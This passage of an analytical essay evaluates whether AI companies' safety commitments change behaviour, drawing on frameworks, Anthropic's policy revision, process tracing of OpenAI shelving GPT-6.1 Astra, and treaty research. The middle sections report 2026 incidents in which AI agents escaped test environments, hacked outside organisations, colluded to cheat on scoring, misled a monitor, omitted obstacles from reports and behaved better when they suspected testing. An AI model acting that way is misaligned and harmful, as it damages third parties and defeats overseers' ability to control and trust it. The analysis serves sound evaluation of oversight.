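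The high scores of early signatories fit several explanations equally well. The White House approached the most prominent developers first, and these had more models to test, larger safety teams and more reason to publish reports, so they would probably have scored well on many of the indicators without signing anything. Alternatively, signing earlier may have given companies more time to improve, or members of the Forum may have learned from each other.

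A low score is also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for measures a company had not made public. They point out that a company might have security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. The 17% average could therefore reflect weak protection or strong protection that companies kept secret. Some commitments also fit some signatories poorly, since not all of them mainly develop models.

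A difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of signing would also need scores for comparable companies that did not sign, and scores for both groups from before the signing date. Researchers could try to reconstruct the earlier scores from archived web pages, although companies have often removed old documents. The estimate would still be too small if the commitments also put pressure on non-signatories.

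Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, to clarify whether they did anything they would not otherwise have done. These reports would help most if they named specific decisions. Because a company has an interest in presenting existing plans as the result of its pledge, a budget or release schedule dated before the signing would be better evidence than the company's own account.

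### What frontier safety frameworks promise

AI companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and twelve developers have since published frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

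The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because those industries developed their methods over decades. But a developer could score 54%, three times the median, by matching the best developer on each criterion. The gap was largest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where this approach would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors.

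Many of the commitments are also worded too loosely to be easily broken. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who would make the final decision. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A company that promises only to consider pausing keeps its promise whatever it decides, so perfect compliance with such a framework would not be evidence that the framework had changed anything.

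Stelling and colleagues assessed what the documents commit companies to do, which may differ from what companies do. A firm could be very careful despite having a vague framework, or ignore an excellent one. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* likewise treats the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain.

Safety frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish one, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The possibility of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. Anyone evaluating California's law should therefore check whether frameworks became less specific after it passed, as well as how often companies broke them.

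### Commitments that become costly

A pledge can change a decision only if the company would otherwise have decided differently, so we learn much more from what the company does when the pledge is hard to keep than when it is easy. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a pledge constrains a company. If the pledge is easy to keep, the company would keep it 95% of the time whether or not it is constrained, so seeing it kept leaves us at 50%. If keeping it would mean losing a lead over a competitor, a constrained company might keep it 70% of the time and an unconstrained one 20%. Seeing it kept would then raise our confidence that the pledge constrains the company to 78%, and seeing it broken would lower it to 27%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on their exact values.

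In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) tried a version of this test on Article VIII. They looked at countries whose governments shifted from right to left, assuming that this changed how much they wanted open capital markets. Using matching, they found that the treaty's effect shrank after such a shift but did not disappear. This is better evidence of constraint than compliance by the government that signed would be, because screening works on the views a government holds when it signs. But a government's place on the political spectrum is only a rough guide to whether it wants to restrict payments, and some of the new governments may not have wanted to.

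The closest equivalent at an AI company came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

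The exception for close competitors rests on a serious argument. If the more careful company stops and its rivals continue, dangerous models may arrive almost as soon, and the careful company will have less money and influence to make them safer. A pledge the company made expecting others to follow could then do more harm than good. Openly revising the pledge is also more honest than formally keeping it while ignoring it.

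The strongest objection is that a pledge to pause is most needed in a close race. A company with a long lead could pause without falling behind, so it might do so even without a pledge. If every developer adopted the same exception, none would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous its models were, because none would be significantly ahead of all its competitors. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern that frameworks measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken across the industry.

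The revision is fairly strong evidence that this pledge could not hold the company to a pause it no longer thought wise. A company can usually rewrite its own framework before it becomes hard to follow, whereas a government cannot formally withdraw its acceptance of Article VIII and must either comply or visibly break its word. A list of broken promises would not include such a rewrite, so Anthropic's record of compliance could look perfect before and after the change.

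While the pledge lasted, the prospect of having to pause could still have led Anthropic to build safeguards earlier than it otherwise would have, just as some governments may have lifted restrictions to sign Article VIII. To test this, we would need to know what the company had planned to spend on safeguards before it made the pledge, and whether managers cited the pledge when they changed those plans.

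A company can still pause after dropping its pledge to do so. Anthropic suspended some of its training in the summer of 2026, months after it dropped its pledge. If the pledge had still been in force, many people would have taken the pause as proof that the pledge worked.

Revisions to safety commitments would be easier to judge if companies explained them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. A company could publish its reasons for each change and wait six months before any weaker rule took effect. During that time it would have to follow the old rule even though the rule had become inconvenient, and outsiders could see whether it did.

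## Comparing AI laboratories after the incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack only practice targets. Because the three companies have different safety arrangements, the incidents may look like a test of those arrangements.

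### What happened at each company

The largest incident happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents bypassed the controls of a closed test environment on 8 July and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

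OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model got into a real company's database. In another, a model released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

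*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cited unnamed sources who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed an incident and, according to Reuters (2026), blamed a mistake by Irregular, the outside company that ran the test. Irregular had also supplied the environments that Anthropic's models escaped.

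The formal safety arrangements differ. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses models and safeguards, and a board committee that oversees its safety and security. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and sets public safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer.

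| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety arrangements | Preparedness Framework, Safety Advisory Group, board committee | Responsible Scaling Policy, safety roadmap, risk reports | Signed the White House commitments; how it oversaw these tests is unknown |
| Who supplied the test environment | OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular |
| Type of event | Many agents escaped a closed environment and attacked together | Single agents used a connection left open by mistake | A model used a connection left open by mistake |
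| Date of event | 11–13 July | January for one, April or later for three | Unknown |
| Date noticed | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July; early signs from late May | 24 July for three, August or later for the fourth | Unknown |
| Date disclosed | 21 July | 30 July for three, after 31 August for the fourth | 5 August |
| Who disclosed it | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July; OpenAI announced its own role | Anthropic | The news site The Information, then Meta |
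| Response | Shut down the main model involved, paused some training, published a technical report | Stopped hacking tests, paused some training, published its analysis | Began an investigation; anything further is unknown |

### Causes the companies shared

When companies with different designs have similar accidents, the cause may be something they have in common. All three companies had models that were good at hacking. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February 2026 that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI's agents looked for such loopholes, but Anthropic's models mostly failed to tell the difference and treated the real internet as part of a test.

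OpenAI and Anthropic also tested in similar ways. Both switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended. METR reports that the designers of OpenAI's test estimate this was true for 30–40% of its target programs, and that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the models turned to real companies after failing to reach a fictional one.

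Anthropic and Meta also shared a supplier. Irregular told NPR (2026) that Meta's incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. The five known incidents at the two companies may therefore stem from that supplier's methods, or from poor communication between it and its customers. If so, the two companies are more like a single case than two independent ones.

This is Mill's method of agreement, so it cannot show which of the shared features, if any, caused the incidents. But a further case shows that this kind of incident can happen without anyone leaving an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

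Design can still matter when incidents have shared causes. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been closed to the internet as intended, and concedes that it largely relied on that one safeguard. More capable models may need more safeguards, as OpenAI found when its agents got out of an environment that was closed. If all three companies lacked the same safeguard, comparing them cannot show how much it would have helped.

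### Why the incident counts cannot rank the companies

Anthropic has the worst record by number of incidents, with four known cases, while OpenAI and Meta have one each. OpenAI has the worst record by number of agents involved, with about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face, compared with seven test runs in all of Anthropic's incidents.

Incident rates are not enough to compare the laboratories. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If it launched 50,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were 1.4% of the total. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or about 0.004%, led to a break-in, so OpenAI's rate would be roughly 330 times higher. But OpenAI's agents recruited each other, so their attack is better treated as one event than as 700. The two companies also ran different tests, and Meta has given no figures for calculating a rate.

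The incident counts also depend on how thoroughly each company searched. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, and found the fourth incident in them. Without that review, Anthropic might still know of only three.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, although one AI model reviewing another may miss what the other missed. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the old transcripts, Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the real systems as simulated.

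Even the type of event in the table depends on the company's own account, which can change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and contrasted them with OpenAI's. After more analysis, it withdrew this judgement and concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A comparison of the two companies in early August would therefore have overstated the difference between them.

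### Speed of detection

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident and at least seven to find the one from January. But OpenAI's incident was much easier to notice, because hundreds of agents took part and left traces on several systems. Its faster detection therefore may not mean that its monitoring was better.

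OpenAI was also fortunate that its agents next acted against its own infrastructure, which triggered the alert on 19 July. This activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Without it, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server. Anthropic had no such help, and the two affected organisations it reached first had not noticed anything.

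The advantage disappears if we count from the first warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were moving through the network, but on-call responders advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first warning.

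These details are better evidence about design than the difference in speed. OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand them. A safety committee near the top of a company can do little about a danger that on-call staff have classed as minor. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it admits that its earlier security work had missed tests run by outside partners. Each company could discover its faults without comparing its record with a rival's.

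### Disclosure and outside pressure

OpenAI announced its role one day after making the connection, and Anthropic announced its first three incidents six days after finding them. It is unclear how long Meta knew about its incident before the press reported it.

A secretive company might have disclosed its involvement as quickly as OpenAI did, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was investigating it, so OpenAI could expect others to discover its role. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of openness, because no victim had complained. But by 27 July Anthropic had told Irregular and begun to notify the affected organisations, any of which could have made the story public. OpenAI's announcement had also made journalists more likely to look for similar cases. Meta's confirmation is the weakest evidence, since it followed a press report, though Meta may have been preparing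 its own announcement.

The cases also influenced each other. Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's record cannot show how long the incidents would have stayed hidden without OpenAI's disclosure, though the company might reply that it was already improving its monitoring.

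Political pressure can explain some of what the companies did, but not the earliest steps. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta in August that called for federal testing standards and disclosure duties. By the time Casar first wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, OpenAI was working with METR and Anthropic had said it was discussing an outside review. Casar's letters could still have affected how much Anthropic published later. On 2 September he asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's and asked again whether there had been other incidents. Anthropic's longer analysis, which included the fourth incident, came out after its post of 31 August, but Anthropic was already planning to publish more when he made that request.

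#### What outsiders could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it disclosed in the report every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some of its drafting decisions.

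METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, which is the more serious limit for judging institutions. It therefore provides strong evidence of what the agents did but little about how well OpenAI's safety arrangements worked. According to The Decoder, METR later argued that a full investigation should also trace the causes in training and check whether the developer's fixes address them, which could take weeks or months.

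Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets staff share confidential information. This may reflect a stronger commitment to outside scrutiny, or Anthropic may only have benefited from going second. METR's findings will be a better guide than the terms of the agreement.

### The training pauses

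Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that both companies also paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks in August and Anthropic for several weeks. The companies stopped different things, so Anthropic's longer pause does not show greater caution. Anthropic paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI had also shut down the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, and by 25 July had stopped all training of models derived from it.

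A pause would be good evidence for a company's safety arrangements if a company without them would have carried on, which is doubtful here. OpenAI's agents had taken control of part of the company's infrastructure, and even a company that cared only about its own property would have stopped to repair the damage. Each company also knew that the other was under scrutiny, which may have made it less afraid of falling behind.

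The timing helps somewhat in choosing between explanations. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and a week before the public knew. Public criticism of its own incidents cannot explain that decision, though fear of future criticism could. The end of the training pause is less impressive, because Anthropic did not wait for outsiders to confirm that its fixes were adequate. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, when METR's independent review was still being planned.

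An earlier decision is more informative because Anthropic made it before any of the summer's incidents were known. In April 2026, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because faulty ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The incidents cannot have prompted the freeze, but commercial motives could have, since a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is also a worse product. The account also comes from Anthropic, which published it after the incidents, when it had reason to look careful. Internal messages from April would show whether safety was the main reason and whether anyone had argued against the delay.

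### Experiments inside one company

Some of the companies' own experiments come closer to a counterfactual than any comparison between the companies. In July, Anthropic noted that the most recent of its three models had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. It thought this fitted a pattern of newer models behaving better, though it warned against concluding much from three incidents. Anthropic later reran the model from different points in the same transcript. In most reruns the model kept attacking, so its good behaviour the first time may have been luck. Developers can repeat this test with any model whose transcripts they keep, although they cannot rerun a safety team's work in the same way.

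Anthropic also tested whether its checks on training environments reduce harm. It further trained a model on 80 environments where the model could cheat, all of which Anthropic's monitoring or reviews had identified. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the retrained model tried to break out of its environment and attack outside systems. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly.

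This comparison holds the company, the model and the test constant, so it is much better evidence than Anthropic's record that the checks matter. But it probably exaggerates their benefit, because this model's extra training used only faulty environments, whereas a company without such checks would train on faulty environments mixed in with many sound ones. The outside systems were also simulated.

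Claims about new safeguards deserve more caution, because the companies built or extended these systems after learning exactly what had gone wrong. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Both may be right, but a better test would use incidents the designers had never seen, such as those at another company. Anthropic has begun to do this by recreating parts of OpenAI's incident, though it used the recreations to test its models' behaviour.

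### What company scorecards measure

Scorecards compare companies by their safety practices instead of their incidents. One example is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. According to Stelling and colleagues, it has 33 indicators in six domains, which cover many company practices besides written safety frameworks.

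Such scores are useful. If one company publishes detailed danger thresholds, others will find it harder to claim that doing so is impractical. Regular scores also show whether a company's commitments are getting weaker. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation.

The people who write a scorecard choose its indicators partly for their expected effect on safety, so a company that scores well has many of the features they believe in. Treating the high grade as evidence that those features make the company safer assumes what we are trying to find out. For example, a scorecard might reasonably give a company credit for using outside testers, yet Anthropic's and Meta's models got out of environments that an outside tester had supplied. Outside testing may still reduce harm overall, but a company's credit for using it is not evidence that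 it does.

Written commitments can also leave out what matters in practice. Stelling and colleagues say they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A document would be unlikely to show that an outside environment had an open connection, or that on-call staff would let a suspicious test continue.

Using the incidents to discredit the scores would be equally wrong. Anthropic had the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' study of frameworks and later disclosed four incidents. That could mean that its framework did little, that the company ran more tests than others, or that the same attitudes led it both to write a better framework and to search harder for failures.

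To test a scorecard, researchers would have to fix the grades in advance and then compare them with later incidents per test run, using the same method to search for incidents at every company. Three companies would be too few, since two unrelated rankings of three companies match exactly one time in six. With twelve companies, the correlation between grades and incident rates would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and even then differences in exposure or in the models themselves could explain it.

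## Tracing what an institution changed in a single case

There are too few AI developers for a reliable ranking, but a single decision at one of them may leave dozens of dated documents. Process tracing uses such records to test a causal claim about one case. The researcher writes down the rival explanations, works out which documents, timing and decisions to expect if each were true, and only then looks for them. The order matters because someone who reads the documents first can usually fit them to the explanation they already preferred.

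### Four tests of an explanation

Suppose a company delays a model by a month. Either its safety team found a flaw, or the company lacked the chips to run the model. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera described four tests that can help to decide between such explanations:

- A **straw in the wind** is slightly more likely under one explanation than the other. The head of the safety team may have cancelled a holiday that week, which fits a newly found flaw but could have many other causes.
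- A **hoop test** is one that a true explanation almost has to pass. If the flaw caused the delay, someone must have found it before the company decided. Evidence that they found it a week later would rule the explanation out, but evidence that they found it a week earlier would prove little.
- A **smoking gun** would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as an email in which the chief executive orders the delay because of the flaw. Failing to find one proves little, since she may have given the order by phone.
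- A **doubly decisive** test settles the matter either way. A complete log in which executives had to record the reason for every delay at the time might do this, but such records are rare.

Bayes' rule expresses all four tests in one formula. Let H be the claim that the flaw caused the delay, and E the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the flaw caused the delay. A researcher who searches properly for a certain memo has an 80% chance of finding it if the flaw caused the delay, and a 20% chance if it did not. Finding the memo raises the probability that the flaw caused the delay to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Not finding it lowers that probability to 20%.

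The invented figures below show how the four tests differ. Confidence starts at 50% in every row.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

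### Invented probabilities and selective archives

Nobody measures these probabilities, so a researcher could choose figures that give the answer they want. However, only the ratio between the two probabilities affects the result, and readers can try their own. If sceptics think the memo is only twice as likely under H, finding it raises their confidence from 50% to 67%. If supporters think it is eight times as likely, theirs rises from 50% to 89%. Both groups should then lean towards H, though by different amounts. If they cannot agree which explanation the memo favours, it cannot settle the question between them, which is also useful to know. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman worked through a case study in this way in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017). They think that asking how likely the evidence is under each explanation helps even without exact numbers.

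Putting numbers on evidence can also make a weak case look strong if the researcher counts the same evidence more than once. Five independent documents, each four times as likely under the hypothesis as under the alternative, would together favour the hypothesis by 1,024 to 1, but five newspaper articles based on one equally strong interview would favour it by only 4 to 1.

A more serious problem is that companies choose which records to keep and publish. Suppose a company has 20 memos about a decision and releases the one that makes its safety team look most influential. Suppose also that each memo independently has a 20% chance of making the team look influential if it was, and a 5% chance if it was not. A memo picked at random would then be four times as likely to make the team look influential if it was. But the company has a 99% chance of having at least one such memo to release if the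 team was influential, and a 64% chance if it was not. Releasing one is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the team was influential.

Researchers can allow for this by asking how likely they would be to see a document under each explanation, given who released it. They can also request in advance every document of a certain kind, such as all the minutes of a release committee. This doesn't help with decisions people made by phone or minutes written to impress a future reader. Those problems are less severe when the records come from people with different interests, such as a safety team and a sales team.

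Rival explanations can also both be true. Sherry Zaks argued in *Relationships among Rivals* (2017) that researchers often wrongly treat them as mutually exclusive. When both can be true, evidence for one is no reason to reject the other, and the formula above gives the wrong answer unless the researcher defines the alternatives more carefully. This problem arises with GPT-6.1 Astra, where safety tests and outside pressure could have worked together.

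### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task or report its work to users well enough (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

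The decision followed the summer's incidents and considerable political attention. A page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office says that after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. Another incident occurred just before the announcement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that an agent in training had reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. The company then stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools until it had added further precautions.

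Asking whether the tests or the pressure stopped the release hides three different claims:

- The test results were enough, so OpenAI would have held the model back even after a quiet summer.
- The pressure was enough, so OpenAI would have held the model back whatever the tests had found.
- It took both, because the test results stopped the release only after the summer had made OpenAI stricter.

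The table lists what we should expect to find if the tests alone, or the pressure alone, explained the decision.

| Evidence | If the tests explain the decision | If the pressure explains it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Clearly bad | No worse than those of models OpenAI released | Worse than the previous version's on two tests that press reports do not name |
| Release standard | Written before July and unchanged | Vague, or rewritten to justify the decision | OpenAI tightened its requirements after July |
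| Other releases that summer | Go ahead if the results are good | Also stop | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Next release | Waits for better results | Waits for attention to fade | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with scrutiny still high |
| Internal messages | Discuss the test results | Discuss Congress, the press and investors | None |

#### What the public evidence supports

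Jain's explanation is weak evidence, because OpenAI would probably have given a safety reason in any case, since it sounds better than fear of Congress. The details make the explanation slightly more credible. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and Mint adds that OpenAI had made the model less "lazy" on difficult tasks, which made it somewhat worse at respecting limits. But these articles all rely on what Jain told the Wall Street Journal, so they amount to a single account from someone with an interest in the answer.

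The explanation based on tests passes a hoop test. To have caused OpenAI's decision to drop the model, the relevant tests must have existed before it. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, already includes tests of whether a model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users.

The release of GPT-6 Astra on that date is better evidence. The Hugging Face attack and the proposed law were already public, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that on one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI appears to act on its tests, since it released this model after good results and withheld the next after bad ones.

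However, the pressure also grew in September. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, reports emerged that an OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health database, and the agent in training reached the chatbot. Suppose we think OpenAI had an 80% chance of releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September if test results drive its decisions, and a 30% chance if pressure does. The release then raises the probability that test results drive its decisions from 50% to 73%. Someone who thinks the pressure became serious only in late September would put the 30% figure much higher and learn little from the release.

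Commercial motives are harder to assess. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected some people to dismiss the decision as a way to impress investors and the public. He found this unconvincing because some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and OpenAI had to drop the model the day before its annual developer conference. But the same investors might have reacted even worse to another incident involving a newly released model, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings. The decision's drawbacks for OpenAI are therefore good evidence against a publicity stunt, but weak evidence against commercial caution.

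OpenAI's later account suggests that its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra depended on both the tests and the events of the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. It also says that OpenAI strengthened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that some new safety and security requirements were in place by 28 August, a month before the decision, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a standard that did not exist in June. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its score of 18.8%. If GPT-6.1 Astra scored between 3.4% and 18.8% on the same benchmark, OpenAI withheld it for behaviour that was better than Sol's.

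The next release makes the standard harder to identify. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, and days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI therefore cannot have required a new model to be at least as good as the last one released on every test. Poor reporting to users was also one of the two reasons Jain gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have reported its work much better than GPT-6.1 Astra but a little worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard.

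The test results probably affected the decision, since pressure alone had not stopped the release of GPT-6 Astra. The summer's events probably increased the results' influence. We can't tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra if it had seen the same results a year earlier.

If the decision required both the tests and the summer's events, both deserve credit, because OpenAI would have released the model in October if either had been missing. There is no need to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%.

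#### Records that would decide the case

The most useful record would be OpenAI's release standard as of June 2026, together with GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores. If the model would have passed that standard, the events of the summer affected the outcome. If it would have failed, the tests alone could have led to the same outcome, provided OpenAI enforced its standards at the time. Researchers could check whether it did by looking for earlier models that failed the standard and went on sale anyway.

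Dated recommendations would also help. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on safeguards. If the group advised in early September against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and leaders resisted until the incident later that month, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that pressure affected the decision. If leaders accepted the advice at once and planned the conference without the model, the tests would look more important.

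Tracing the decision would not show how much harm it prevented. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to keep using the same underlying model for future versions, so the shelving may have delayed some risks by only seven weeks. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Better test results may therefore be partly due to the model behaving well when it suspects a test.

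### Scoring an institution against a counterfactual

Once researchers have estimated what would have happened without an institution, they can ask how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a simple score in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000):

score = (no-institution level − actual level) / (no-institution level − best attainable level)

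A score of 0 means the institution changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything possible. Suppose a country has 70 serious AI incidents a year with a regulator, would have had 100 without one, and would have had 20 with the best possible regulator. The score is (100 − 70) / (100 − 20), or 0.375. If the country would have had only 80 incidents without the regulator, the same 70 incidents give a score of 10 / 60, or 0.17.

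Helm and Sprinz applied the score to European treaties on air pollution and found that the treaties had reduced emissions but fell well short of the best attainable result. Their estimates of emissions without the treaties relied partly on expert judgement. Oran Young objected in *Inferences and Indices* (2001) that such hypothetical levels are too hard to establish for anyone to rely heavily on the score. The reply is that any claim that an institution succeeded already assumes what would have happened without it, and calculating the score requires stating that assumption. An evaluator can then report a range, such as 0.17 to 0.375, instead of a single figure.

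The estimate of the best attainable level needs the same caution. If the best possible regulator could only have reduced incidents to 50, the score in the first example rises from 0.375 to 0.6. An institution can look better because its evaluators expect less of it. The score also doesn't reflect the scale of the problem, since an institution that prevents one of two avoidable accidents scores the same as one that prevents 500 of 1,000.

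### Whether the Montreal Protocol caused cuts or recorded them

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out. CFC production has since almost disappeared, and many people regard the treaty as the most successful environmental agreement.

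James Murdoch and Todd Sandler questioned the Montreal Protocol's early influence in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997). They studied how much countries cut CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989, when the treaty had barely begun to apply. The pattern fitted what self-interested countries might have done without a treaty. Richer countries, for example, tended to cut more. Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the treaty was largely symbolic and recorded cuts that governments were already willing to make.

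The treaty may have caused cuts made before its limits began, because companies and governments could see the limits coming. Early cuts alone therefore don't mean the treaty fails the hoop test that a cause must come before its effect. The order of events is similarly hard to interpret for Article VIII of the IMF treaty, since some governments may have lifted their restrictions in order to sign.

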